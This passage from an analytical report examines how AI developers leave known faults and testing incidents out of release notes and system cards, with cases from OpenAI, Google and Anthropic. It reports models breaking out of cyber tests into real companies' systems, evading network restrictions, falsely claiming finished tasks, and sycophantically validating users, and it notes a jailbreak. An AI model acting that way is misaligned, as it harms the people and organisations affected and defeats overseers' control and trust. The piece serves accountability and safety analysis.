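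The accounts may conflict less than they seem. Validating people in over-the-top language is a fault of tone and style, so a tester could have complained about it without using the word "sycophancy". OpenAI also acknowledged that it had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, and some of that discussion could have taken place in the Slack channel. The claim that nobody "explicitly flagged" sycophancy during hands-on testing could therefore be literally true and still mislead readers about what the team understood.

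They also seem to differ on when the expert testing took place. Hill and Valentino-DeVries place the vibe check after the A/B test, as the last check before the full rollout. OpenAI's description of the process lists expert testing before the A/B test, though OpenAI may not have meant the list as a strict order. If the testers gave their feedback first, OpenAI could have designed the A/B test to look for what bothered them. Otherwise, they were objecting to a candidate that had already won that test.

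Later retellings describe a stronger warning than the Times reported. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, the Model Behavior team "warned against the release" and management approved it despite these concerns. Hill and Valentino-DeVries don't report that the team asked anyone to stop the launch, and they don't name who made the decision. They also don't date the Slack channel, although it comes before the launch in their narrative.

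The dated messages from that channel would settle most of this. If they predate 24 April and describe HH as sycophantic, OpenAI's wording was evasive. If the team opened the channel to discuss earlier versions, or sycophancy in general, OpenAI's account is credible. The testers' written feedback and whatever the decision-makers read before approving the launch would also help, because the decision-makers could not have overruled a diagnosis that stayed in Slack and never reached them. In July 2025 Georgetown Law asked for this kind of evidence, including the internal messages and the name of whoever authorised the release.

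Such documents may still emerge in litigation. Fortune (2026) reported in June that several states had subpoenaed OpenAI over user safety. Florida sued the company that month, and the state's attorney general accused it of suppressing internal safety warnings, according to the Associated Press' *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman* (2026). Eight more states sued in October, alleging that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable in ways that encourage users to trust it. No court has established the allegations, as Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026) notes.

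### How much a vague objection is worth

Whichever account is right, OpenAI had to weigh an at least partly subjective objection against encouraging numbers. A calculation with invented figures helps show how much the objection should have counted.

Suppose that 5 per cent of updates have a serious fault. Testers object to 60 per cent of the faulty updates and, because they are sometimes wrong or merely dislike a change, to 15 per cent of the sound ones. An A/B test passes 90 per cent of sound updates. How many faulty ones it passes depends on whether users dislike the fault. If they do, only 20 per cent of faulty updates pass. If they enjoy it, as many people enjoy flattery, 80 per cent pass. Among 4,000 updates, the numbers come out like this:

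| | Faulty | Sound | Chance of a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| All updates | 200 | 3,800 | 5% |
| Testers object | 120 | 570 | about 17% |
| Testers object, A/B result is good, users dislike the fault | 24 | 513 | about 4.5% |
| Testers object, A/B result is good, users like the fault | 96 | 513 | about 16% |

The objection more than triples the chance of a fault, though most updates that draw an objection are still sound. A good A/B result ought to cancel the alarm if users would have noticed and disliked the problem. If users like the problem, the same result is almost worthless, and the chance of a fault stays close to where the testers left it. (The calculation assumes that testers and users err independently, which is only roughly true.)

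It was crucial for OpenAI in April 2025 to know whether its users would reject a bad update. They probably would have rejected one that garbled mathematics, but there was good reason to doubt that they would reject a change in personality, because the model had been trained on users' approval.

The dispute over what the testers said affects the estimated chance of a fault, because testers are less likely to make a specific complaint by mistake than a vague one. Suppose they call an update sycophantic in half of the faulty cases and only 3 per cent of the sound ones. Their complaint then raises the chance of a fault to about 47 per cent, and a good A/B result from users who like flattery lowers it only to about 44 per cent. On these assumptions, if the Times is right about what the testers understood, and they passed it on, the model OpenAI launched had a nearly even chance of being faulty,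 compared with closer to one in six on OpenAI's own account.

### Hindsight and false alarms

Hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable once it has happened, makes the testers' unease seem more persuasive now than it could have seemed on 23 April. The public knows about the objection to HH because HH failed. Testers may also have felt that several earlier updates were slightly off, but if those updates caused no trouble, OpenAI had no reason to write a postmortem about them.

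That missing number matters because if testers object to sound updates as often as to faulty ones, an objection leaves the chance of a fault at 5 per cent. OpenAI could count past objections, but its five major updates to GPT-4o were too few to estimate a rate with any confidence. It has not published a record of those objections.

A rule that any objection blocks an update would also have drawbacks. In the invented example, OpenAI would hold back 690 of its 4,000 updates, and 570 of those would be sound. Testers might well keep quiet if they knew that a passing remark could stop months of work.

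Even so, a 16 per cent chance of a serious fault is high. It means about five sound updates for every faulty one, so withholding them all is worthwhile if a faulty launch does more than about five times the damage of an unnecessary delay. At 4.5 per cent, a faulty launch would have to do more than about 21 times the damage of a delay. Delaying the April update would have denied users somewhat better memory and help with science for a week or two. Launching it exposed users of ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week, to a model that, as OpenAI later put it, could end up "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions". Withholding the update looks like the better choice even without hindsight, provided that somebody had thought such a fault possible.

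OpenAI could also have held HH back to find out what the testers had sensed. With perhaps a few days' work, it could have asked them for the conversations that bothered them and written similar prompts, such as requests for an opinion of a terrible business idea. When a user asked after the launch about a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea "has potential". If such a test caught 80 per cent of faulty updates and wrongly flagged 10 per cent of sound ones, a bad result would raise the 16 per cent chance of a fault to about 60 per cent, and a good one would lower it to about 4 per cent. Either result would make the decision much easier.

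Expecting OpenAI to have considered flattery is only partly hindsight. The Model Spec already had a section telling models not to be sycophantic. Fortune (2025) quotes Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, who was troubled that OpenAI had deployed a model so clearly at odds with its own goals. OpenAI also knew that it had just added users' approval to the training. A reviewer who considered these facts alongside a complaint about tone had a fairly obvious reason to test for sycophancy.

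### What users read at launch

In its release note of 25 April, OpenAI told users that it had improved memory and problem-solving in science and mathematics. It also mentioned "subtle changes" to the model's responses that made it "more proactive and better at guiding conversations toward productive outcomes". This may be a favourable description of what Model Behavior disliked, a chatbot too eager to keep the conversation going. Neowin (2025) reported OpenAI's claim that the model had better "vibes", and said the company was not sharing updated benchmarks because the improvements were harder to quantify.

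OpenAI had already published vague impressions from testers when they were favourable, which weakens the defence that such impressions are no basis for a public statement. Its note of 27 March 2025 reported, under the heading "'Fuzzy' improvements", that early testers found the model "seems to better understand the implied intent behind their prompts", and said OpenAI was curious whether users would agree. In January it had told users that GPT-4o was now more enthusiastic with emoji and asked what they thought. In April it could just as easily have written that some testers found the new tone off and that it wanted to hear from users who noticed it.

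Such a sentence would often be a false alarm. On the invented figures, about 17 per cent of notes would carry a caution and most of the cautions would concern sound updates, so readers might learn to skip them. But an unnecessary sentence does far less harm than an unnecessary delay, so it is reasonable to publish a doubt that is too weak to stop a launch. A caution would also have helped users who noticed the flattery on the first day to recognise it as a possible fault in the product.

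### Whether OpenAI kept its promises

In the postmortem, OpenAI promised to block launches based on proxy measurements or qualitative signals of bad behaviour, "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". It also promised to tell users about updates "whether 'subtle' or not" and to include known limitations in its announcements. It planned to add sycophancy evaluations to its launch process, give spot checks more weight, and in some cases let volunteers try a model in an "alpha" phase before release.

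In the postmortem that made the promise about limitations, OpenAI also told users that they now had an earlier version with "more balanced responses". This was the March update, known internally as GG. OpenAI restored it partly to keep its gains in mathematics, science and coding, as Hill and Valentino-DeVries report, and it again became the model that most people used. The description "more balanced" was accurate compared with HH, but it left out that Altman, the chief executive, considered GG too sycophantic as well. His remark about "the last couple of" updates had covered both versions.

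The release notes did improve for a few weeks. On 12 May OpenAI posted an entry about a minor change to GPT-4o's instructions for generating images. In the June note announcing an update to ChatGPT's voice feature, it disclosed a fault known before launch, as it had promised. Testing had revealed occasional drops in audio quality, including unexpected variations in tone and pitch. OpenAI also disclosed that earlier problems with unintended sounds persisted. Three days later it listed limitations for o3-pro, a slower and more reliable version of its o3 model, but these were missing features, such as image generation.

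After that, the practice seems to have lapsed for the kind of update that had caused the trouble. Between October 2025 and May 2026, the notes have six entries on changes to the responses or personality of the Instant models, the fast versions that handle everyday conversation in ChatGPT. All six describe improvements, and none names a behavioural fault in the new version. Users sometimes learned of a fault when OpenAI announced its repair. On 3 March 2026, for example, OpenAI praised the conversational flow of GPT-5.3 Instant, and on 16 March it announced an update to reduce "teaser-style phrasing" such as "You'll never believe…". OpenAI may have discovered the teasers only after 3 March, so this doesn't prove that it broke its promise, but six updates in a row without any known limitation would be remarkable.

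OpenAI also made at least one change without promptly recording it in the notes. On 10 January 2026 it reduced the time that GPT-5.2 Thinking, a model that reasons before it answers, spent on questions at two settings, because users preferred faster responses. It accidentally reduced the time at a third setting as well. The entry explaining this is dated 4 February, 25 days later. OpenAI may not have noticed the accident for a while, but it made the other two reductions deliberately, and its promise to announce even subtle changes covered them.

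The record for the rest of 2026 is mixed. In August OpenAI gave free users a new default model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Help Net Security's *OpenAI drops ChatGPT text chat limits for free users* (2026) reports that in an internal test on financial, medical and legal prompts, answers with at least one factual error were about 62 per cent less common than with the outgoing model. This is far more measurement than users got in April 2025, although they can't tell from a relative reduction how often the new model is still wrong. The Model Release Notes, whose latest item is from 18 August, have no entry for the change. On 26 October OpenAI announced GPT-6.1 Terra in its separate ChatGPT release notes, which gave details of plans, settings and regional restrictions but no behavioural limitations.

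The Irish Times' *‘You do not answer to corporations or governments’* (2026) reports that in September OpenAI disclosed six incidents of "unexpected or concerning" behaviour by its models under a new framework for reporting misalignment. The headline refers to systems that hid errors. The public could learn more from regular reports of this kind than from a line in a release note, but such reports don't replace OpenAI's 2025 promise to tell users about a fault when they receive the update that contains it.

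It is harder to check whether OpenAI now blocks launches over model behaviour, because its release notes record only the updates it launched. In July 2025 Georgetown Law found that the company had published no technical details of its fixes and had not arranged independent verification of them. Some indirect evidence suggests that OpenAI took the fault seriously. GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, was less validating, and a team from Common Sense Media and Stanford found it better at detecting mental health problems, though it missed harmful patterns in longer conversations.

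The commercial pressure that had favoured HH continued. In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, according to four employees cited by Hill and Valentino-DeVries. An accompanying memo set a goal of 5 per cent more daily users by the end of the year. Lambert, who had spoken to people training model behaviour at several companies, wrote in May 2025 that retention "isn't remotely on their radar". He may be right about the researchers, but Turley was clearly watching it. The real test of the promise will come when testers dislike an update that brings more people back each day. OpenAI has not publicly described a case since April 2025 in which it held back such an update because testers objected.

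## How a known problem is left out of launch documents

Once OpenAI had decided to launch the April 2025 update, its testers' doubts could have reached users only through a short release note. Bigger launches come with longer documents, but a finding can still be left out without anyone meaning to hide it. Somebody has to write it down, decide that it applies to the final model, find a section where it fits and get it past any reviewers before launch day, and it can be lost at any of these steps.

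### Launches without a safety report

Sometimes the developer writes no report. In 2025 OpenAI reserved system cards for "big new launches", so the GPT-4o updates had none. GPT-4.1 also launched without a card, on 14 April 2025, although it was a new family of models and OpenAI said it outperformed some existing models, particularly at programming. OpenAI spokesperson Shaokyi Amdo told TechCrunch that there was no card because "GPT-4.1 is not a frontier model" (quoted in AllSides, 2025).

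According to Kahn and Nolan (2025), in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, OpenAI meant that its reasoning models, such as o3 and o4-mini, beat GPT-4.1 on many benchmarks. They add that OpenAI advertised GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o, and that OpenAI's tests of GPT-4o had found some risks, though not enough to make it unsafe to release. Without a report, outsiders couldn't tell whether GPT-4.1 had crossed that threshold.

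The policy makes sense if the aim is to spend scarce testing time on catastrophic risks, but it is a poor guide to the faults users will meet, because a model can be popular without being at the frontier. CyberScoop's *Outside experts pick up the slack on safety testing* reports that SplxAI, a company that attacks AI systems to test them, tested GPT-4.1 after its release. SplxAI built a financial-advice chatbot with 11 security rules and ran more than 1,000 simulated conversations. With the same instructions, GPT-4.1 was three times as likely as GPT-4o to go off topic and allow deliberate misuse. Rewriting the instructions from scratch helped, but took the team four to five hours.

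SplxAI's tests don't show that anyone had warned OpenAI about GPT-4.1. SplxAI is an AI testing company, it tried only one kind of chatbot, and OpenAI had said the new model needed more explicit instructions. But if OpenAI's own testers had seen the same weakness, there would have been no safety report in which to disclose it.

OpenAI now seems to publish system cards for some less prominent models. In May 2026 it issued the *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* for a fast chat model, the type most similar to GPT-4o.

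### What a system card has room for

A fault that fits none of a system card's sections is easy to leave out. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) runs to more than 40 pages and has sections on disallowed content, accidental deletion of data, resistance to attacks, health, hallucination, deception, bias and the risk of severe harm, but none on style or manner.

Developers also change the list of risks they assess before release. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion, a model's ability to talk people into harmful acts or false beliefs, from its list. According to CyberScoop, the company said it would deal with such misuse by investigating influence campaigns and making its licensing stricter. After that, a tester who found a new model alarmingly persuasive had less reason to expect the finding to appear in the model's card.

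Vagueness can also keep a warning out of launch documents, but it is a less serious obstacle than developers sometimes suggest. The GPT-5.5 card includes some impressions that SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, formed in open-ended conversations with the model. SecureBio thought the model reasoned well about science but had "blind spots on dual-use topics", meaning topics where the same knowledge can serve both research and weapons. This judgement had no score attached, much like the testers' remark that GPT-4o felt off. OpenAI included it because the card had a section on biology and OpenAI had asked SecureBio to contribute to it. OpenAI also collected feedback from nearly 200 early-access partners before launching GPT-5.5, but the card has no section on what they said.

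### The goblins in GPT-5.5

GPT-5.5 often mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in its metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to GPT-5.1. After users complained in November 2025 that GPT-5.1 was oddly familiar with them, staff checked its answers for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen the word "goblin" a few times asked them to include it. They found that its use in ChatGPT had risen by 175 per cent since the launch of GPT-5.1, but this did not worry them much.

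Mentions of goblins increased with GPT-5.4. A second analysis found that two-thirds of them came from the 2.5 per cent of responses in the "Nerdy" personality, a style that users could select. OpenAI had trained the model with a reward meant to encourage that style, and the reward tended to favour answers that mentioned creatures. The habit then spread to answers in other styles, perhaps because OpenAI reused some of the model's own answers as training material. OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the training data.

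By then OpenAI had started training GPT-5.5. When employees began testing it in Codex, the company's coding tool, they "immediately noticed" the goblins, and OpenAI added an instruction to suppress them. It launched the model on 23 April 2026, according to its *Introducing GPT-5.5* (2026), and published the system card the same day. The card's text does not mention goblins. OpenAI lists only one later change, made on 24 April, which concerns safeguards for software developers who use the model.

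The habit became public through the instruction, which OpenAI had posted on the code-sharing site GitHub with the rest of the Codex prompt, according to Gizmodo's *‘Never Talk About Goblins’*. It forbids mentioning goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons unless they are clearly relevant to the user's question. Slashdot quotes Ars Technica's finding that the ban appears twice in more than 3,500 words of instructions for GPT-5.5 and is absent from those for earlier models in the same file. Wired wrote about it on Tuesday 28 April, according to PC Gamer's *After days of speculation over hard-coded anti-goblin bias from OpenAI*. OpenAI published its explanation the next day, six days after the card.

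Anyone can look for faults by comparing a new model's prompt with the old one and noting any new prohibitions. A new prohibition does not always point to a fault, though. The Codex prompt also tells GPT-5.5 to avoid emojis unless asked, which may be a matter of taste. It warns against commands that can destroy a user's work, and the card does describe that fault. On a difficult set of coding tasks, the model preserved the user's work only 57 per cent of the time. It became certain that the goblin ban reflected a fault only when people at OpenAI confirmed it. Nik Pash, who works on Codex, said the habit was one of the reasons for the ban, according to Futurism.

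The method also requires access to the system prompt. Codex's prompt is public because the tool is open source. Willison (2026) writes that Anthropic is the only major AI company to publish the system prompts of its chat products.

The goblin problem counts as an undisclosed warning if only the system card is considered. Before launch, staff knew about this specific fault and understood it well enough to write a countermeasure. The ban in the public prompt is at most partial disclosure, because users can't learn from it how often the model breaks the ban or whether the same thing happens outside Codex. The fault was mostly harmless, and OpenAI cheerfully told the story once people asked. The company probably left the problem out of the card because a safety report had no obvious place for it, rather than to conceal it.

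### Averages, fixes and reviews

A summary can obscure a finding even when the document has a section on it. OpenAI wrote that GPT-5.5 "performs on par with GPT-5.4-Thinking" across nine categories of disallowed content. A simple average of the nine scores is only slightly lower for GPT-5.5, at 91.8 per cent compared with 93.6. But on extremism, acceptable answers fell from 100 to 92.5 per cent, and on self-harm, unacceptable answers rose from 1.3 to 4.1 per cent. OpenAI noted that most of the declines were not statistically significant and that it had chosen difficult prompts, so these figures don't show that GPT-5.5 was dangerous in ordinary use. Readers can see them only because OpenAI published the whole table.

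Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that GPT-5.5 rarely acted deceptively in testing, with one exception. When Apollo gave it an impossible programming task, the model claimed to have finished it in 29 per cent of samples, compared with 7 per cent for GPT-5.4. An overall rate of deception would have hidden this result, which a programmer would want to know.

Developers may also leave out a finding because it came from an earlier version and they believe they have fixed the problem. Microsoft's comment that the Indian test used "earlier models" is close to this explanation, but Microsoft did not give it as a reason for leaving out Gupta's complaint. A developer can instead report the problem along with its doubts about the fix, as OpenAI did in the card for GPT-5.5. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, had spent six hours developing a jailbreak that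 got the model to answer every malicious hacking question OpenAI supplied. OpenAI then changed its safeguards, but AISI could not check the final setup because the version it received had a configuration problem.

Legal, security and commercial reviewers may also remove a finding, and the industry's public promises allow for this. At the White House in 2023, companies including Google promised to publish tests of dangerous capabilities "to the extent that these are responsible to publicly disclose". At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, they promised to be transparent about their safety work except where doing so would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". They said they would still share those details with their home governments. Both pledges appear in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and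 Kahn, 2025).

A cut of this kind is hard to document because drafts stay inside the company. OpenAI says its safety advisers judged GPT-5.5's hacking safeguards from "an internal version of this report", but does not explain how that version differs from the public one. *Experts say Gemini 2.5 safety report is too thin* (Gülen, 2025) reports that Google keeps some safety findings for a separate audit. Neither practice is evidence that a reviewer removed a known fault from a draft, and the public accounts of Bing and GPT-4o don't describe such a removal either.

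### A report that arrives after the launch

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a model card, claiming that the model led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". On 2 April a spokesperson for Google DeepMind, the division that builds Gemini, told Nolan and Kahn that the company had tested the model before release and that the documentation was "forthcoming". Google's six-page *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) is dated 16 April, three weeks after the launch.

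According to Techsoma, Google's reason was that the model was still "experimental" and that a full safety report would follow once it was widely available. Google later said it would publish a detailed technical report only once per model family. That longer report appeared in late June. Google called any suggestion that it had broken its commitments "inaccurate".

Google labelled the model "experimental" but was making it widely available to American college students by mid-April. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a think tank in Washington, thought Google either hadn't finished its safety tests or had decided to hold back the results until everyone could use the model. If the spokesperson's statement of 2 April was accurate, Google already had results on launch day, which makes the second explanation more likely.

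Sixty British lawmakers accused Google DeepMind of a "breach of trust" in August 2025. They wanted Google to treat a model as deployed as soon as the public can use it (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*). Google replied that it was keeping its commitments.

The reporting on Gemini 2.5 Pro doesn't identify a particular fault that Google knew about and left out, so the delay alone doesn't count as an undisclosed warning. But when a late card describes a fault, readers can't tell whether the developer knew about it at launch or learned of it from early users. OpenAI created the same uncertainty earlier in 2025, when it released its Deep Research tool weeks before the system card. Transformer's *Google breaks its promises* reports that OpenAI shared some information about its tests in the meantime when asked, but this didn't help ordinary users.

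### What outside testers may publish

Outside testers could publish a finding that the developer leaves out, if their agreements allow it. An agreement can require confidentiality, bar publication before a set date, or give the developer a say over the text. In the GPT-5.5 card, OpenAI summarises work by SecureBio, Apollo Research, AISI and others but does not say what any of them may publish independently. It comes closest with SecureBio, which tested two pre-launch versions. OpenAI writes that SecureBio plans to test the deployed model too and "to report any differences as needed", but not whether it will report them to the public.

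The card includes results that are unflattering to OpenAI, such as the false claims about the programming task and AISI's jailbreak. That is a good sign, but readers still can't tell whether a tester wanted to include something else. Knowing the terms on which testers can publish would help readers interpret a tester's silence. If a tester is free to publish and adds nothing to the card, they probably agree with its summary, but silence may not mean agreement if they need OpenAI's permission.

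Readers also need to know who the testers are, because a journalist can't ask an unnamed tester what the company left out. Google at first would not confirm whether AISI had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, and confirmed it only in its reply to the lawmakers. The AI Agent Index notes that Google mentions outside red teamers for the Gemini app but doesn't name them.

SplxAI avoided the problem of early access by waiting until GPT-4.1 was public and testing it as any customer would. Its results therefore came too late to inform anyone at launch.

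### Reasons for leaving things out

Developers have some good reasons to omit what their testers find, since a detailed account of a dangerous fault can help people exploit it. The Hacking Policy Council, an industry group, has argued that even a duty to share red-team results with the government could "inadvertently create significant security risks", according to Transformer. This is a strong argument for withholding the wording of a jailbreak but a weak one for withholding that it exists, since OpenAI disclosed AISI's success without explaining the method. The argument hardly applies to flattery or insults, because knowing that a chatbot flatters people is of little use to an attacker.

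Somebody also has to sort the test reports before a developer publishes them. Different testers report the same fault in different words, some mistake a network problem for a fault in the model, and some just dislike its style. If the developer published everything, users might never find the one report that mattered to them. Developers already sort the reports when they decide what to fix before launch, and a fault serious enough to need a special instruction in the prompt has already been selected at least once in that process.

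A tester's impression may be wrong, and publishing it could damage a sound product's reputation. The developer can reduce this risk by describing the impression as unconfirmed and saying how many testers shared it.

Deciding whether to disclose a fault is hardest when it was found in a version that never reached the public. A model can change a great deal in its last weeks of training, and users gain nothing from a list of problems they will never meet. But the developer should be able to show that it tested the final version for the same fault. OpenAI found the cause of the goblins and removed it from later training, but GPT-5.5 still had them because its training had already begun. If the developer has not repeated the test, it does not know whether the fault is gone, and users have a reason to hear about it.

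Developers also have an incentive not to report known faults. A company that reports its faults can look worse than a competitor that never searched for any, and its staff may learn to avoid writing down awkward observations. Voluntary reporting could therefore put the most careful developer at a disadvantage. I think this is the best argument for requiring every developer to report known faults in the same way, although a requirement would not stop staff from writing less down.

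### A short list or every complaint

A developer could publish a short list of known issues with each launch, as OpenAI promised to do after the GPT-4o episode. For GPT-5.5, the list could have mentioned the goblins and the instruction against them. Each entry would be most useful if it included the version in which testers saw the fault, how often it occurred (if measured), and whether the developer had retested for it.

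A short list is weak because the developer chooses what goes on it. Publishing every complaint would let outsiders check that choice, but it would also expose working attacks and testers' private conversations, and few people would read it all. Gupta's complaint was on Microsoft's public forum for almost three months before Schmidt drew attention to it, so even a detailed and accurate public report can go unnoticed.

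A reasonable compromise is to publish the short list, the rule for choosing entries and the number of reports left out, and to let an independent reviewer read the full record. The reviewer could have asked why the release note left out the testers' doubts about GPT-4o. Gupta's complaint would probably have escaped this check as well, because the reviewer would have seen it only if Microsoft's support desk had passed it on.

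## Incidents in testing that were disclosed only after other launches

In the summer of 2026, several developers discovered that models under test or in internal use had acted on real outside systems without authorization. Some launched a new model before publicly disclosing such a test incident. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5 in July while investigating three breaches. OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra in September, after learning that one of its agents had opened non-public Medicare files.

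The warnings about Bing and GPT-4o concerned the product about to launch, or an earlier version of it. A test incident may involve a different model, so it is less obvious that the launch documents should mention it.

### How a test could reach real companies

Before a launch, developers measure how well a model can attack computer systems. In a common exercise called capture the flag, testers hide a piece of information in the network of a fictional company and tell the model to break in and retrieve it. They switch off the safeguards included in customers' versions to see what the model itself can do. The exercise is safe only if the network is sealed off from the internet.

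Irregular, a security firm in Tel Aviv, ran cybersecurity exercises for several developers, and some of its test environments were connected to the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes this to a misunderstanding between the two companies. Anthropic told its Claude models in the prompt that they had no internet access, but they did. The models came across real systems, mostly took them for part of the exercise, and gained access to three organisations' systems.

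The three models involved behaved differently. Opus 4.7 reached a database of real customer or business records and continued after recognising that the company was real. Mythos 5 considered whether it was on the real internet, rejected the idea, and then affected 15 outside systems. An internal test model stopped when it concluded that its target was real, but it had already gained access.

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a sealed test and entered the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. This prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. It found six in which Claude had entered real systems, or about one in 23,500.

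Until then Anthropic had generally reviewed only a sample of such transcripts, as it acknowledged a month later in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Sampling can easily miss something so rare. A random check of 1 per cent of those runs would have had about a 6 per cent chance of including any of the six, and a check of 10 per cent would probably have missed all six. That makes it easier to believe Anthropic's statement that neither it nor Irregular knew about the open connection before late July.

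The earliest breaches date from April, so at least one had probably happened by the time Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 on 30 June, but the company could not have reported it. As with Gupta's complaint about Sydney, the evidence existed but nobody responsible for the launch had read it. The transcripts were an even weaker warning than the complaint, because Gupta was at least trying to alert Microsoft.

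Anthropic notified Irregular on 27 July. TechRadar's *Google’s Gemini hacked three companies during Irregular AI ‘capture-the-flag’ testing* reports that Irregular was also testing Meta's models, and that the firm said "all relevant labs were notified in late July". Google and Meta therefore probably learned of their own incidents within days of Anthropic.

### What happened when

The table gives the dates for each incident. A reader would have to establish the date or check the launch documents before classifying any case with an "unconfirmed" entry.

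| Incident | When it happened | When the developer knew | Launched before disclosure | In the launch documents? | How it became public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Claude models enter three organisations | From April | 23–24 July | Claude Opus 5, 24 July | Not in the card's summary or cyber chapter | Anthropic's own post, 30 July |
| Anthropic: Mythos 5 acts on the live internet in a test by AISI | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | AISI's report, 4 August |
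| Google: a Gemini model enters three companies | May | Late July | Any Gemini model launched before 18 September | Almost certainly not | Google's confirmation after press questions, 18 September |
| Meta: incident in testing by Irregular | Unconfirmed | Probably late July | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Meta's disclosure, 5 August |
| OpenAI: agents enter Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | Only a day passed | Does not arise | OpenAI's disclosure, 21 July |
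| OpenAI: an agent opens non-public Medicare files | 18 June | August | GPT-6 Astra, from 3 September | Probably not | OpenAI told the Australian government on 10 September; date of publication unconfirmed |
| OpenAI: earlier incidents with an internal model for long tasks | Before 20 July | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | OpenAI's description, 20 July |

TechRadar suggested that Google's incident in May might be the earliest of the series, but Anthropic's go back to April.

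### Opus 5 and Anthropic's six days

Anthropic began its review on Thursday 23 July. The same day, it found transcripts in which Claude might have reached the internet, and it stopped all its cyber evaluations. It had identified all three incidents by Friday 24 July, the day it launched Opus 5. On Monday 27 July it began notifying the three organisations, none of which had contacted it about a breach. It had reached two of them when it published its account on Thursday 30 July.

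The 24 July version of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 does not mention the breaches in its executive summary, its chapter on cyber testing or its sections on what internal monitoring had found. Anthropic is unlikely to have mentioned them elsewhere in the card, since it had not yet told the victims. The card may have gone online some hours before staff identified the last of the three incidents. But Anthropic had probably halted its evaluations by then, so at least some people in the company knew that something might be badly wrong.

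The omission is more noticeable because Anthropic reported in the card that Opus 5 had solved 33.7 per cent of a set of simulated attacks developed by Irregular. Nothing shows that the breaches happened in that benchmark, but a reader of those results would have wanted to know that other tests by the same contractor had been open to the internet.

Anthropic also disclosed some lesser incidents with Opus 5. In one, an early version tried to get back into a service without permission after it was accidentally logged out. In others, the model tried to get round restrictions on its network access. Anthropic said such attempts occurred in under 0.01 per cent of monitored responses, "a rate comparable to that of Mythos 5".

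That comparison shows why an incident with one model can matter to the launch of another. Anthropic was using Mythos 5 as its standard for acceptable behaviour just as it was finding out that Mythos 5 had done something much more serious than its monitoring had suggested. Adding a few runs would hardly have changed the rate, but it would have changed how readers understood the finding that a model gets round restrictions about as often as Mythos 5.

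The internal test model may have been an early version of Opus 5. Anthropic called it "our latest model" on 30 July, six days after launching Opus 5, which could suggest a connection, but the label alone doesn't establish one. If it was an early version, Anthropic launched a model that it knew, or was about to learn, had entered a real company's systems in testing. Otherwise, the card left out a fact about Anthropic's testing and its other models, but not about Opus 5 itself.

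### A check that came too early

Anthropic had tried to avoid omissions. It gave Mythos 5 a near-final draft of the card's chapter on alignment (whether the model behaves as its developer intends) and access to many of the company's internal Slack channels, and asked whether the draft left out any important concerns. Mythos 5 compared the draft with records that included channels for tracking incidents.

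In the review that Anthropic published, Mythos 5 identified two main shortcomings in the draft, neither of which concerned outside systems. The draft did not cover how Opus 5 behaved when directing other AI agents, and it understated how often Opus 5 made confident claims and later retracted them. Anthropic revised the draft in response.

The obvious explanation is that Anthropic ran the check before 23 July, when the channels contained nothing about the breaches. The reviewer was one of the three models involved, but there is no sign that this affected the result. Comparing the draft with the company's internal records is a sensible idea, and few developers have described doing anything like it. To catch a late warning, though, somebody has to repeat the comparison on launch day, when people are busiest and least keen to reopen the text.

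### Delay or omission

Anthropic said nothing about the breaches on 24 July, which looks like a delay in disclosure. It had known of them for a day at most. It needed to work out what had happened from long transcripts, and the victims might not yet have fixed the weaknesses that Claude had used. It published within six days, while still trying to reach the third organisation, and nothing suggests that a journalist forced it to.

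Launch documents can be incomplete even when the developer had a good motive for delaying disclosure. Anthropic could have added a sentence to the card saying that it had halted its cyber evaluations while it investigated possible access to outside systems, without naming a victim or giving an attacker anything useful. It had a fair reason to wait a few days, since a first reading of transcripts is often wrong and an alarming sentence about an unfinished investigation might have misled more people than it informed. But that doesn't explain why it couldn't add the sentence afterwards. Anthropic promised in the same card to add results from a bug bounty (a programme that pays outsiders to find weaknesses), so it accepts that a card can change after launch.

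The delay probably did customers little harm, because the models in the breached tests ran without the safeguards Anthropic puts on its public models, and the company says those safeguards would have blocked what happened. The delay mattered more to people judging Anthropic's overall claim that Opus 5 posed a "very low" alignment risk, since they lacked the most relevant recent evidence for six days.

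Anthropic might also have argued that there was no misbehaviour to report. In its July post, it called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (the harness is the software that runs a model during a test). If that fully explained the incidents, the people who set up the tests were at fault, and the first condition for an undisclosed warning would not be met.

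By 31 August, Anthropic was still blaming its security arrangements, but it had also listed two faults in the models. They had explained away evidence that they were on the real internet and had been willing to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic said it had described both tendencies in earlier system cards.

The earlier cards gave some warning of the incidents but were too general to count as disclosure. In the Opus 5 card, for example, Anthropic reported that the model sometimes took forbidden actions in training or argued its way around an explicit rule. A careful reader could have guessed that such a model might cause trouble in a poorly isolated test, but could not have learned that Claude models had entered the systems of three real organisations, one of them a security company.

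### Google's decision not to publish

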